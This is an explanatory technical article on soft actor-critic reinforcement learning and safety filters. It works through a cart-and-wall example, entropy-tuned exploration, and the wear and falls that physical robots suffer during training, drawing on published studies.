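# Soft actor-critic and safety filters: can an unconstrained learner be kept safe while it learns?

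## Learning by trial and what a safety filter is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and scoring the results. Its applications include drones, cars, robot arms and power systems. Soft actor-critic is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps its choice of action as random as the task allows. This randomness is harmless in a computer simulation, but on a physical machine some of the random actions end in a fall or a collision. One proposed remedy is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and add a safety filter, a separate program between the learner and the motors that checks every action and replaces the dangerous ones.

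### A cart and a wall

Take a cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its *state* consists of two numbers: the distance $d$ to the wall, in metres, and the speed $v$ towards it, in metres per second. A negative $v$ means that the cart is reversing. Every 0.1 s a computer chooses an *action*, here an acceleration $a$ between −2 and +2 m/s², where positive values push the cart towards the wall. If the acceleration stays constant during the step, the next state is

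$$v' = v + 0.1a, \qquad d' = d - 0.1v - 0.005a.$$

After each step the computer receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Here, the reward increases as the cart gets closer to a loading mark just short of the wall. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. In soft actor-critic, it is a neural network that gives a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one run, from a starting state until a time limit or an accident ends it.

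Learning means adjusting the policy so that the expected *return* goes up, and the return is a weighted sum of all rewards to come:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead (ten seconds, for the cart) counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The sum has no term for the wall. A crash affects learning only to the extent that it lowers the reward, for instance by ending the episode early, and a learner that starts with no knowledge can discover this only by crashing.

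### Where the problem came from

After a crash in a simulator, the learner can be reset and try again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most of the theory of exploration assumed something like a reset. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state.) The standard guarantees relied on *ergodicity*, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the learner can recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption because no policy can get it flying again. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before a standard algorithm had explored much.

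Moldovan and Abbeel defined a policy as safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever the experimenters call the machine back, some return policy brings it to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it also rules out some safe exploration. They tested the method on grid worlds, including a model of Martian terrain.

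In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how a learner could avoid, or at least minimise, the damage its exploration causes. Avoiding damage and minimising it are different goals, and the field has not always distinguished them. Their 2015 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the field its usual definition, covers methods that respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

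A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed "safe exploration" as a research problem and briefly described a rudimentary safety filter. In its example, a robot helicopter has a hard-coded override that takes over from the learned policy and gains height whenever the craft gets too close to the ground. This is often enough for real projects, provided that only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The paper also suggests a more general version, in which a model predicts whether an action would take the machine out of a region known to be safe.

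Engineers already do much of the dangerous learning in simulation, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicts that some real-world exploration will remain necessary because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Research on safety filters has also stayed mostly in simulation. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found 47 papers whose methods offer hard guarantees, and only a handful of these report physical experiments.

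### Three aims under one name

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean that the policy is safe after training, that few accidents happen during training, or that none do. Counting accidents requires a *failure set*, the set of states that the machine must never enter, such as contact with the wall. A *violation* is one entry into this set.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained soft actor-critic to drive a simulated car without a safety filter and with each of two filters. In one task the car had to reach a goal past four pillars, and in the other it had to drive around a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method five times and counted violations over 100,000 steps in the first task and 150,000 in the second. Without a filter, the only deterrent was that a violation ended the episode, and the learner committed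 many violations early on, then fewer as it learned to avoid them. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe reduced violations but did not eliminate them. With a filter that simulated ahead at every step to check whether the car could still come to a stop, there were no violations.

Training without violations does not guarantee a safe policy either. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of filters that compute their checks while the machine is running, concludes that guaranteed safety requires the filter in operation too, whether or not the policy trained with one. If the cart's filter has replaced every dangerous acceleration, the learner has never experienced a crash, so its policy may still command full speed at the wall, and the cart would carry out that command if the filter were removed.

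Rare failures can still add up during training. Suppose the cart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the wall at each step. Over 100,000 training steps, which take less than three hours of driving, the expected number of crashes is ten. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of safety filters, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) accept rare failures for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car on the road. They also point out that a guarantee that allows a small probability of failure allows failures even when all its assumptions are true. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, says explicitly that the agent should respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. People hope a safety filter will meet the strict version of this requirement, with no violations from the first step on.

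### The loop with a filter in it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described two places for the filter, which it called a shield. The shield can come before the learner and provide a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and correct its choice. The second arrangement suits soft actor-critic better because an acceleration can take any value in a range, which makes the safe actions awkward to list.

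Each step then runs as follows. The policy reads the state and gives a *proposed action*. The filter predicts where that action would lead. If the machine could still avoid failure for ever afterwards, the filter lets the action through; if not, it substitutes another. The motors carry out the result, the *executed action*. The learner records the old state, an action, the reward and the new state, and uses such records to improve the policy. (Which action it should record, the proposed or the executed one, turns out to be a real design choice.)

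Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes +2 m/s². One step later it would be 1.09 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s, and full braking from that speed takes 1.21 m. The cart would not have hit the wall yet, but it could no longer stop in time, so the filter rejects the proposal. The filter would allow coasting, which leaves the cart 1.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where it needs 1 m to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

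### The claim as an argument

The claim that a filter makes training safe has three premises.

1. The designers can write the harm as a set of states to avoid.
2. They know a *safe set* before training, that is, a set of states from which some control can avoid failure for ever without leaving the set, and training starts in it.
3. The filter finds a safe substitute in time, on a model close enough to the real machine.

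It follows that nothing the learner proposes causes failure. The proof is by induction. The machine starts in the safe set, every executed action keeps it there, and the safe set contains no failure states. Krasowski and colleagues prove their basic proposition this way. The proof needs no assumptions about the learner, so it holds even if the learner chooses actions at random. The corresponding theorem of Oh and colleagues covers any sequence of policies from any algorithm.

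So all the weight falls on the premises, and people have doubted each of them.

Moldovan and Abbeel challenged premise 1 before much had been published on safety filters. They constructed a small decision problem in which a safe policy and a policy that is certain to end in a trap both start with the same action in the same state. They argued that an action can't be labeled safe or unsafe by itself, because safety also depends on how often the machine visits a state, and that we should speak of safe policies instead. Their argument holds when designers tolerate some risk, as in their example, where the safe policy is safe only at level 0.8. A designer who tolerates no risk can forbid any action after which some risk would remain whatever the machine did next. Harm that builds up over many visits, such as wear in a gearbox, requires adding the accumulated load to the state instead. Alshiekh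 and colleagues handle rules about time similarly. The rule "An open valve stays open for at least three seconds" can be checked at a single instant if the state includes a record of how long the valve has been open.

A harder problem is making the list complete, because a filter does not protect against a harm that nobody wrote down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the examples of a power grid and a search-and-rescue operation, where designers are unlikely to anticipate every possible catastrophe. The cart is an easy example because its list has only one entry.

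Premise 2 requires knowledge from outside the learning process, which seems unavoidable. García and Fernández observed in their survey that a learner exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. The initial knowledge can be modest. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts with a few points that its users know to be safe and cautiously expands the set. Hsu and colleagues note that some safe set is nearly always easy to name. For example, a robot standing still in a static environment without touching anything can safely remain still. It is harder to find a safe set large enough to work in.

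Premise 3 concerns the physical machine. Krasowski and colleagues state that hard guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do that bears on safety. Suppose the cart is again at 1.3 m and 2 m/s, but the floor is wet, so the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the filter's model. The filter lets the cart coast, as before. Stopping now takes 1.33 m, but the cart has only 1.1 m left, so it hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s even though the filter's code is correct. A late check can also cause a crash. At 2 m/s the cart covers 0.2 m per step, twice the margin left after coasting, so a check that takes one step too long can be enough. Hsu and colleagues add that a model in discrete steps may miss a violation between two steps. They read a safety guarantee as a statement about specified operating conditions, which seems the only defensible reading, and a wet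 floor may or may not be among those conditions. The simulated car's clean record is little evidence for this premise, because predicted and actual motion can agree exactly in a simulator.

Even if all three premises hold, the result may still be useless. A filter could satisfy them by replacing every action with full braking until the cart stops, then keeping it there. The cart would never hit the wall, but it wouldn't learn anything either. The argument needs two more premises for the result to be useful.

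4. The learner still improves on filtered experience.
5. The best policy it can reach is as good as the best safe one.

Oh and colleagues cite reports from control engineering of policies that don't account for the filter and repeatedly output unsafe actions, so that the machine chatters, switching back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections. Their own theorem gives a more favourable result for a *perfect filter*, which uses the largest safe set and changes an action only if that action would take the machine out of the set. If the machine's dynamics and the rewards don't change over time, any algorithm that converges on ordinary learning problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, and the best policy it can find, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

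## How soft actor-critic explores

A safety filter intervenes only when the learner proposes an unsafe action, so how much it intervenes depends on how the learner explores. Many learning algorithms explore through random noise that a programmer adds to their actions and can turn down. Soft actor-critic instead includes randomness in the objective it maximises. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), by a larger team, revised it later that year into roughly its present form.

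### Reward plus entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choice of action is. If the policy $\pi$ gives action $a$ the probability density $\pi(a|s)$ in state $s$, its entropy there is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\ln \pi(a|s)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}$ means the average over actions drawn from the policy. Suppose the action lies between −1 and 1. A policy that picks uniformly has density 1/2 everywhere and entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible value. A policy that picks uniformly from a narrower band has lower entropy, and the figure turns negative once the band is narrower than 1. It has no lower limit.

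Soft actor-critic looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right].$$

The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much reward the algorithm will give up for one more unit of entropy. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the ordinary objective. Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. The original paper scaled the rewards instead of using a separate temperature, and its results were sensitive to the scale. On Ant, a simulated walking task, small rewards left the policy nearly uniform, and it failed to exploit them. With large rewards, the policy improved quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck on a poor solution.

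### The critic and the policy

The *critic* is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. In the soft version it counts future entropy as well. Two equations define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a|s)].$$

The left equation gives an action the value of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. The right equation gives a state the average value of the policy's actions there, plus $\alpha$ times the entropy. Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. To solve it, one starts with any guess for $Q$, puts it into the right-hand sides, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. A state where many actions are about equally good gains value, because the policy can act randomly there without losing much reward. So the algorithm favours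 reaching such states as well as acting randomly in them.

Next comes the policy. In each state it should make the average of $Q - \alpha\ln\pi$ as large as possible. With $Z = \int \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)\,da$, that average can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a) - \alpha\ln\pi(a|s)] = \alpha \ln Z - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q(s,\cdot)/\alpha)}{Z}\right).$$

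The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, the best choice is

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{Z}.$$

An action whose estimated return is $\alpha$ lower than another's is therefore 2.7 times less likely, and one whose estimated return is $5\alpha$ lower is about 150 times less likely. No action has probability zero, however low its estimated return.

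Alternating the two steps gives *soft policy iteration*. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that it converges to the best policy in the class the designer allows, provided that the set of actions is finite and both steps run to completion. Soft actor-critic meets neither condition, because it works with continuous actions and takes one small gradient step on each neural network in turn. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) still describes methods of this kind as poorly understood in theory. Its guarantee covers finite problems and requires many critic updates between policy updates, whereas soft actor-critic usually makes one of each. Nobody has proved that soft actor-critic converges with neural networks, even without a filter, so the theorem of Oh and colleagues does not settle premise 4 (learning on filtered experience) for this algorithm.

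### How often the cart's policy crosses a limit

Put the cart 1.3075 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. An acceleration of 1.0 m/s² leaves it 1.1025 m away at 2.1 m/s, and full braking from that speed takes exactly 1.1025 m. So 1.0 is the most that a filter could allow. Suppose that the critic's estimate in this state is

$$Q(a) = -2(a - 0.8)^2,$$

which puts the best action at 0.8, a little under the limit. (Adding a constant to $Q$ would change nothing, since it cancels in $Z$.)

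OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, an online tutorial with code, uses $\alpha = 0.2$ by default. At this temperature, the ideal policy is proportional to $\exp(-10(a-0.8)^2)$. A Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is proportional to $\exp(-(a-m)^2/2\sigma^2)$, so $2\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.22$ m/s². The limit is 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, and about 19% of the proposed actions exceed it. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.07 m/s², which puts the limit 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.2% of the proposed actions exceed it. At ten actions a second, a cart that stayed in states like this one would exceed the limit almost twice a second with $\alpha = 0.2$ and about once every 40 seconds with $\alpha = 0.02$.

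The critic is the same in both cases, with its highest value at an action of 0.8. The excess comes entirely from the temperature and the shape of $Q$ around its peak. If $Q$ falls away from its peak at $m$ as $-k(a-m)^2$, the policy's variance is $\alpha/(2k)$, so the policy spreads more widely where $Q$ is flatter. A critic trained without any crashes has learned nothing that would make $Q$ steep near the limit.

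### What the policy network computes

For most critics $\exp(Q/\alpha)/Z$ is a shape that a computer cannot sample from directly. The policy network therefore outputs two numbers per action dimension, a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and the program computes

$$u = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\varepsilon, \qquad a = \tanh(u),$$

with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The function tanh squashes any number into the range −1 to 1, and for the cart the program then multiplies by 2 to get m/s². *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this squashed Gaussian the most common action distribution in continuous control. Because tanh bunches values up near the ends of the range, the density needs a correction:

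$$\ln\pi(a|s) = \ln \mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2) - \ln(1-\tanh^2 u),$$

summed over the dimensions if there are several.

Writing the action as a function of the state and an outside noise $\varepsilon$ is the *reparameterisation trick*. The training loss for the policy is the average of $\alpha \ln\pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)$, and since $a$ is now a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the program can differentiate through the critic. Haarnoja and colleagues preferred this to the older likelihood-ratio method because it gives less variable gradient estimates. The slope of $Q$ moves the mean towards better actions. The entropy term widens the spread, and the curvature of $Q$ narrows it. In the cart example, ignoring the squashing, the part of the objective that depends on $\sigma$ is $\alpha\ln\sigma - 2\sigma^2$. It is largest when $\sigma^2 = \alpha/4$, which for $\alpha = 0.2$ again gives $\sigma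 = 0.22$.

In principle, a maximum-entropy policy chooses equally often among actions that are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The standard version of soft actor-critic can't fully do this because its policy is a single Gaussian, which can't have a separate peak for each side with a gap between them.

### Learning from stored data

The learner keeps its records of past steps in a *replay buffer*, which in the 2018 settings held a million of them. For each update it draws 256 of them at random and moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

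$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s').$$

The minimum is over two critics, which the algorithm trains from different starting points. A policy trained to maximise a single critic's estimate tends to find the places where that estimate is too high, and the error feeds back into the next targets. Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts this. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using one critic, but using two made learning significantly faster. The bars mark slow-moving copies of the critics, which move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones at each update and keep the target from changing abruptly.

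This target does not depend on which policy chose the stored action $a$. The buffer supplies the reward and next state that followed $a$ in $s$, and the current policy is used only at the next state, to draw a fresh $a'$. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason soft actor-critic is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from data that another policy produced. That other policy may be an earlier version of the current one, a human operator, or a policy whose actions pass through a filter.

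*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the standard algorithm for training walking robots in simulation, is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just collected. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) call this tolerable in simulation, where data is quick to collect, but a critical bottleneck on hardware, where every step takes real time. In their settings, PPO goes over each batch of data five times and then discards it. Soft actor-critic, in its 2018 settings, makes one update with 256 samples per step, so each recorded step is used in 256 updates on average.

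Learning in fewer steps means fewer hours on the machine and, at a given accident rate per step, fewer accidents. The four-legged robot that learned to walk with soft actor-critic in 2018 needed about two hours of data. In the same paper, a three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve to a set position in 3 hours when it had the valve's position as an input. An earlier study reported 7.4 hours for PPO on that task. These were separate experiments, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much time reusing data saves.

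### A temperature that keeps the exploration going

Choosing $\alpha$ by hand is awkward, since the right value depends on the size of the rewards, and those grow as the policy improves. The second 2018 paper therefore turned the problem round. The user specifies a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, and the algorithm solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi(a_t|s_t)] \ge \bar{\mathcal{H}}.$$

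A standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price on breaking it, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price until the constraint holds. Here the price is the temperature. At each update the program takes a small step to reduce

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[-\alpha\ln\pi(a|s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}],$$

which equals $\alpha$ times the gap between actual and target entropy. If the policy is more random than the target, $\alpha$ falls; if it is less random, $\alpha$ rises, much as a thermostat works. The convergence theory for this procedure assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that it worked in practice on all their benchmark tasks.

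The entropy constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can act precisely where that increases reward and more randomly elsewhere, but it cannot act precisely everywhere. When the state is fully visible, some deterministic policy earns the most reward possible. Maximizing reward therefore pushes entropy down to the minimum the constraint allows, and Haarnoja and colleagues expected it to stay there.

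The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for the cart and −6 for a simulated runner with six joints. A Gaussian has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2) \approx 1.42 + \ln\sigma$. Setting this equal to −1 and ignoring the squashing gives $\sigma = e^{-2.42} \approx 0.09$ on the range −1 to 1. *TAAC* (2021) describes the same target as the entropy of a uniform distribution over 18.4% of the range. The cart's range is twice as wide, so its standard deviation is 0.18 m/s².

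The target stays the same throughout training, so even after a million steps the policy must still vary by this much on average, and exploration does not die out. If every state had the critic of the earlier example, tuning would settle at $\alpha = 4\sigma^2 \approx 0.13$, and 13% of the proposed accelerations would exceed the limit for as long as training lasted. In a real run, the percentage could be lower near the wall, because the policy can be more random in states where acceleration matters less. The constraint does not require this, so it happens only if the rewards make precision near the wall worthwhile. Adding a filter does not change the calculation, because the formula uses the entropy of the proposed actions rather than the executed ones.

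The rule for setting the target entropy is a heuristic, and *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) argues that it ignores the width of the action range. If an action can only vary between −0.005 and 0.005, even a uniform choice has an entropy of just −4.6. The policy then cannot reach a target of −1, so the temperature grows without limit. The rule makes sense only if the programmer first rescales the actions to a range like −1 to 1.

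Many implementations do not use the policy at the start of training. OpenAI's tutorial code draws the first 10,000 actions uniformly from the allowed range to improve early exploration. For the cart, that means almost 17 minutes of random accelerations, half of them stronger than 1 m/s² in either direction. After training, practitioners usually switch off the randomness and use the mean action, which generally earns more reward.

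### Where other learners get their randomness

Soft Q-learning, the predecessor of soft actor-critic, has the same objective. Its critic estimates the value of the best possible policy, and a second network learns to draw samples from the distribution the critic implies. Convergence depends on how well the second network approximates that distribution. In soft actor-critic, the critic evaluates the policy that the network actually has, so a crude Gaussian policy is less of a problem. In the 2018 benchmarks, soft Q-learning could learn every task, but more slowly and with worse final results than soft actor-critic.

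Like soft actor-critic, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and takes the minimum of two critics. TD3's policy is deterministic, so it explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses FastTD3, a recent version for humanoid robots, and draws the standard deviation of this noise from the range 0.01 to 0.05. An engineer worried about exceeding a limit can lower these numbers directly. The corresponding setting in soft actor-critic is the entropy target, which fixes only the policy's average entropy over states.

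PPO samples its actions from a distribution and learns how wide to make it. It usually gets a small entropy bonus, weighted 0.005 to 0.01 in Sabatini and colleagues' settings. But nothing holds the entropy at a chosen level, so the policy can become nearly deterministic as it improves.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested what the built-in randomness contributes by comparing soft actor-critic with a deterministic variant that used fixed noise. They trained each five times on the simulated humanoid, and the deterministic variant's results varied far more from run to run. The variant differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term, but it suggests that removing the randomness would make training less stable.

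### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

The core algorithm has changed little. Kleuker and colleagues say that current implementations follow the second 2018 paper, with one or two soft critics, targets that look one step ahead, and no separate network for $V$. The open-source library Stable-Baselines3 has automatic temperature tuning and an option for targets over several steps (*Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.sac*). *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) also tunes the temperature automatically, and uses the algorithm to refine a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

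Other variants try to learn more from each recorded step. REDQ and DroQ make many updates per step and rely on groups of critics to stay stable, which can add computation, as *FastDSAC* (2026) notes of such methods. Another approach is to use targets that look several steps ahead. In theory this is dubious with stored data, because the targets then include actions that an older policy chose. Kleuker and colleagues tried it without any correction in a study of about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, and it improved performance, most clearly on tasks with continuous actions.

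The largest changes to exploration come from work that trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Seo and colleagues' FastSAC trains a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They found that a common implementation, which lets the standard deviation before squashing rise to about 7.4, sometimes explored too much and became unstable. They capped the standard deviation at 1.0 and started the temperature at 0.001. But they raised the entropy target, to 0 for walking and to minus half the number of dimensions for imitating human motion. For actions between −1 and 1, a target of 0 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24 per joint, compared with 0.09 under the 2018 rule. In simulation, where a fall does no damage, more lasting randomness than the old default worked better. They also averaged the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one.

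Sabatini and colleagues concentrated on the first minutes of training. If the range of motion set in the software is much wider than the task needs, the squashed Gaussian spreads actions across all of it, and the robot moves erratically from the first step. They took the range from the robot's joint limits and set the initial standard deviation to 0.15 instead of 1. On the cart, with the Gaussian's mean at zero, the smaller standard deviation would cut the share of first accelerations above half strength from 58% to about 1 in 4,000. With these and other changes, soft actor-critic matched PPO's returns on simulated four-legged robots and beat them on humanoids, though it took longer to compute and varied more between runs.

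All of this training, including the falls, took place in simulation. Seo and colleagues then ran finished policies on real humanoids. Sabatini and colleagues want the same algorithm to keep learning on the robot itself, but they leave this to future work. During that learning, the algorithm would send its random actions to real motors.

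## Why this exploration breaks limits on a physical machine

On a physical machine, soft actor-critic's exploration breaks limits and causes damage in several separate ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Small chances over many steps

Because the policy never rules out any action completely, it will eventually propose an unsafe one if the machine spends enough time in states where unsafe actions are possible. If the chance of a violation averages 1 in 10,000 per step, the expected number of violations over 160,000 steps is 16. If the steps are independent, the chance of having none is $e^{-16}$, about one in nine million. For a 99% chance of no violations, the rate would have to be below 1 in 16 million steps.

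In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, to walk in two hours. Training took 160,000 time steps over about 400 episodes of at most 500 steps each. Four hundred full episodes would have made 200,000 steps, so many must have ended early, though not necessarily in a fall. Someone had to reset the robot by hand whenever it fell or drifted too far away, and Haarnoja and colleagues warned that too many falls would eventually damage it. They also had to add penalties to the reward for tipping too far forward or back and for stretching the front legs under the body, the most common failures that required a manual reset.

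Later work needed fewer steps. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the A1, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg, in under 20,000 steps, or about 20 minutes. They used DroQ, a variant of soft actor-critic that makes many critic updates per step. At 1 violation in 10,000 steps, the expected number of violations drops from 16 to 2. The robot certainly fell more often than that early on. After ten minutes it was taking large steps but couldn't yet keep its balance, and it settled into a more cautious gait only after fifteen.

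Smith and colleagues prepared for falls by covering the indoor floor with foam tiles, putting a protective shell on the robot and using a separate learned policy to get it back on its feet. These measures made falls less damaging and easier to recover from, but not less frequent. To reduce the number of falls, they changed the default pose after early trials on the real robot. The policy could move each joint only a little from this pose.

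One kind of fall came from the reward, not from random noise. The reward initially used forward speed measured along the robot's own body. A body that is tipping over moves fast in that direction, so the robot dived onto its head. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

### Danger that the critic learns about late

The critic's estimates reflect a danger only after the replay buffer contains records of it. Before the cart first crashes, the critic extrapolates its estimates for states near the wall from states further away, where getting closer earned more reward.

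Even after a crash is recorded, the learner takes time to link it to the action that caused it. Suppose the cart is again 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, but this time the proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² is let through. One step later, it hasn't touched anything, and the reward has gone up because the cart is closer to the loading mark. But even with full braking from then on, the cart hits the wall 0.75 s later, at 0.7 m/s.

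The crash is recorded at the eighth braking step, but the mistake was the acceleration before the first. The crash directly lowers the critic's estimate only for the step in which it happens. Each earlier estimate falls only after the slow-moving copy of the critic has lowered its estimate for the following step. The copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic with each update, so it lags by about 200 updates. Over eight steps, the delay adds up to about 1,600 updates, or 160 s of driving at one update per step, even if the critic fits every new target at once. A neural network also generalises between similar states, which can shorten the delay but can also lower the estimates for safe states nearby.

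Ending an episode before the actual failure gives the learner the failure signal earlier. Smith and colleagues ended episodes when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees. This threshold helps the learner but doesn't prevent the fall, since a robot at that angle may be unable to recover.

### Why a cap on the actions is not a filter

An engineer could instead limit the size of the actions, which works for harms that depend on the action alone. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot they designed to survive learning. Its joint limits and leg geometry keep it from colliding with itself, whatever positions the policy commands.

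Whether the cart hits the wall also depends on its state, and a cap on acceleration also limits braking. With accelerations between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s², the cart needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1 m. At that speed and 1.3 m from the wall, it can stop with the full range but not with the smaller one. A filter would forbid strong acceleration in this state and leave full braking available.

The Open Ant has a similar trade-off. It can keep walking after rolling onto its back only if its knees have their full 140° range, but Lupu and colleagues restricted them to a 20° range for training with soft actor-critic.

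A cap can also apply to the wrong quantity. In Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, a robot arm had to place coloured beads. A fixed, pretrained vision-language-action model turned random numbers into arm movements, and soft actor-critic learned which numbers to feed it. The policy chose 32 numbers at a time, and a tanh function kept each between −5 and 5, but this did not directly limit the arm's movements. In a run of 32 attempts, the arm made unintended contact with the table.

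Some of the numbers had drifted close to the cap, with a maximum of 4.96 in the last batch. Over the final 200 updates, the two critics' estimates differed about six times as much for the policy's proposals as for the numbers in the replay buffer, and were on average 4.43 higher for the proposals. The policy was moving towards inputs that had high estimates but little data behind them, although this doesn't prove that errors in the estimates caused the contact.

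The experiment capped the model's input, and it shows that a bound on one quantity need not bound another that depends on it. It doesn't test what happens when engineers cap motor commands. Lu and colleagues state that bounding the noise guarantees nothing about collisions, forces or joint limits without further assumptions about the model, the controller and the surroundings. For their main real-robot experiments, they switched to a method that imitates the inputs from successful attempts.

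### Jerk and wear

Exploration can damage a machine even when no single action is dangerous. Soft actor-critic draws fresh noise at every step, so the commands keep jumping even when the policy's mean stays the same. With the usual entropy target, the cart's accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.18 m/s². The difference between successive accelerations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.18 \approx 0.25$ m/s², and the motor has to follow a new jump ten times a second. When training starts with uniformly random actions, the standard deviation of this difference is 1.6 m/s² during that phase.

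Raffin, Kober and Stulp, in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), warned that such jerky motion can damage motors and increases wear. They considered independent noise unusable in practice on a robot called David.

Lupu and colleagues give an unusually full account of what broke while they were developing the Open Ant. Its feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, the leg housings cracked and plastic gears wore down. The power supply also cut out briefly at times, probably because vibration was shaking a plug loose. A leg broke during one training run, and a missing screw may have contributed. The paper attributes this run to soft actor-critic in one place and to a simpler algorithm in another. Lupu and colleagues blame the damage on impacts with the ground, loads on the joints and accumulated stress. Walking causes all of these too, so we can't tell from this list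 how much of the damage came from exploration noise.

They responded mostly by using stronger parts, including rubbery socks for the feet and motors larger than a robot of this size would normally need. They also cut the random start from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to avoid damage. At 0.12 s per step, this shortened the random movement from ten minutes to four, and the robot earned about as much reward as before. With these changes, soft actor-critic learned to walk in all five 80-minute trials on the standard robot and all five on a cheaper version.

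### Smoother noise

Smoothing the commands before they reach the motors can reduce jerk, but Smith and colleagues found in simulation that it slowed learning. Their explanation is that a smoothed command depends on earlier actions, so the state no longer contains everything that determines what happens next.

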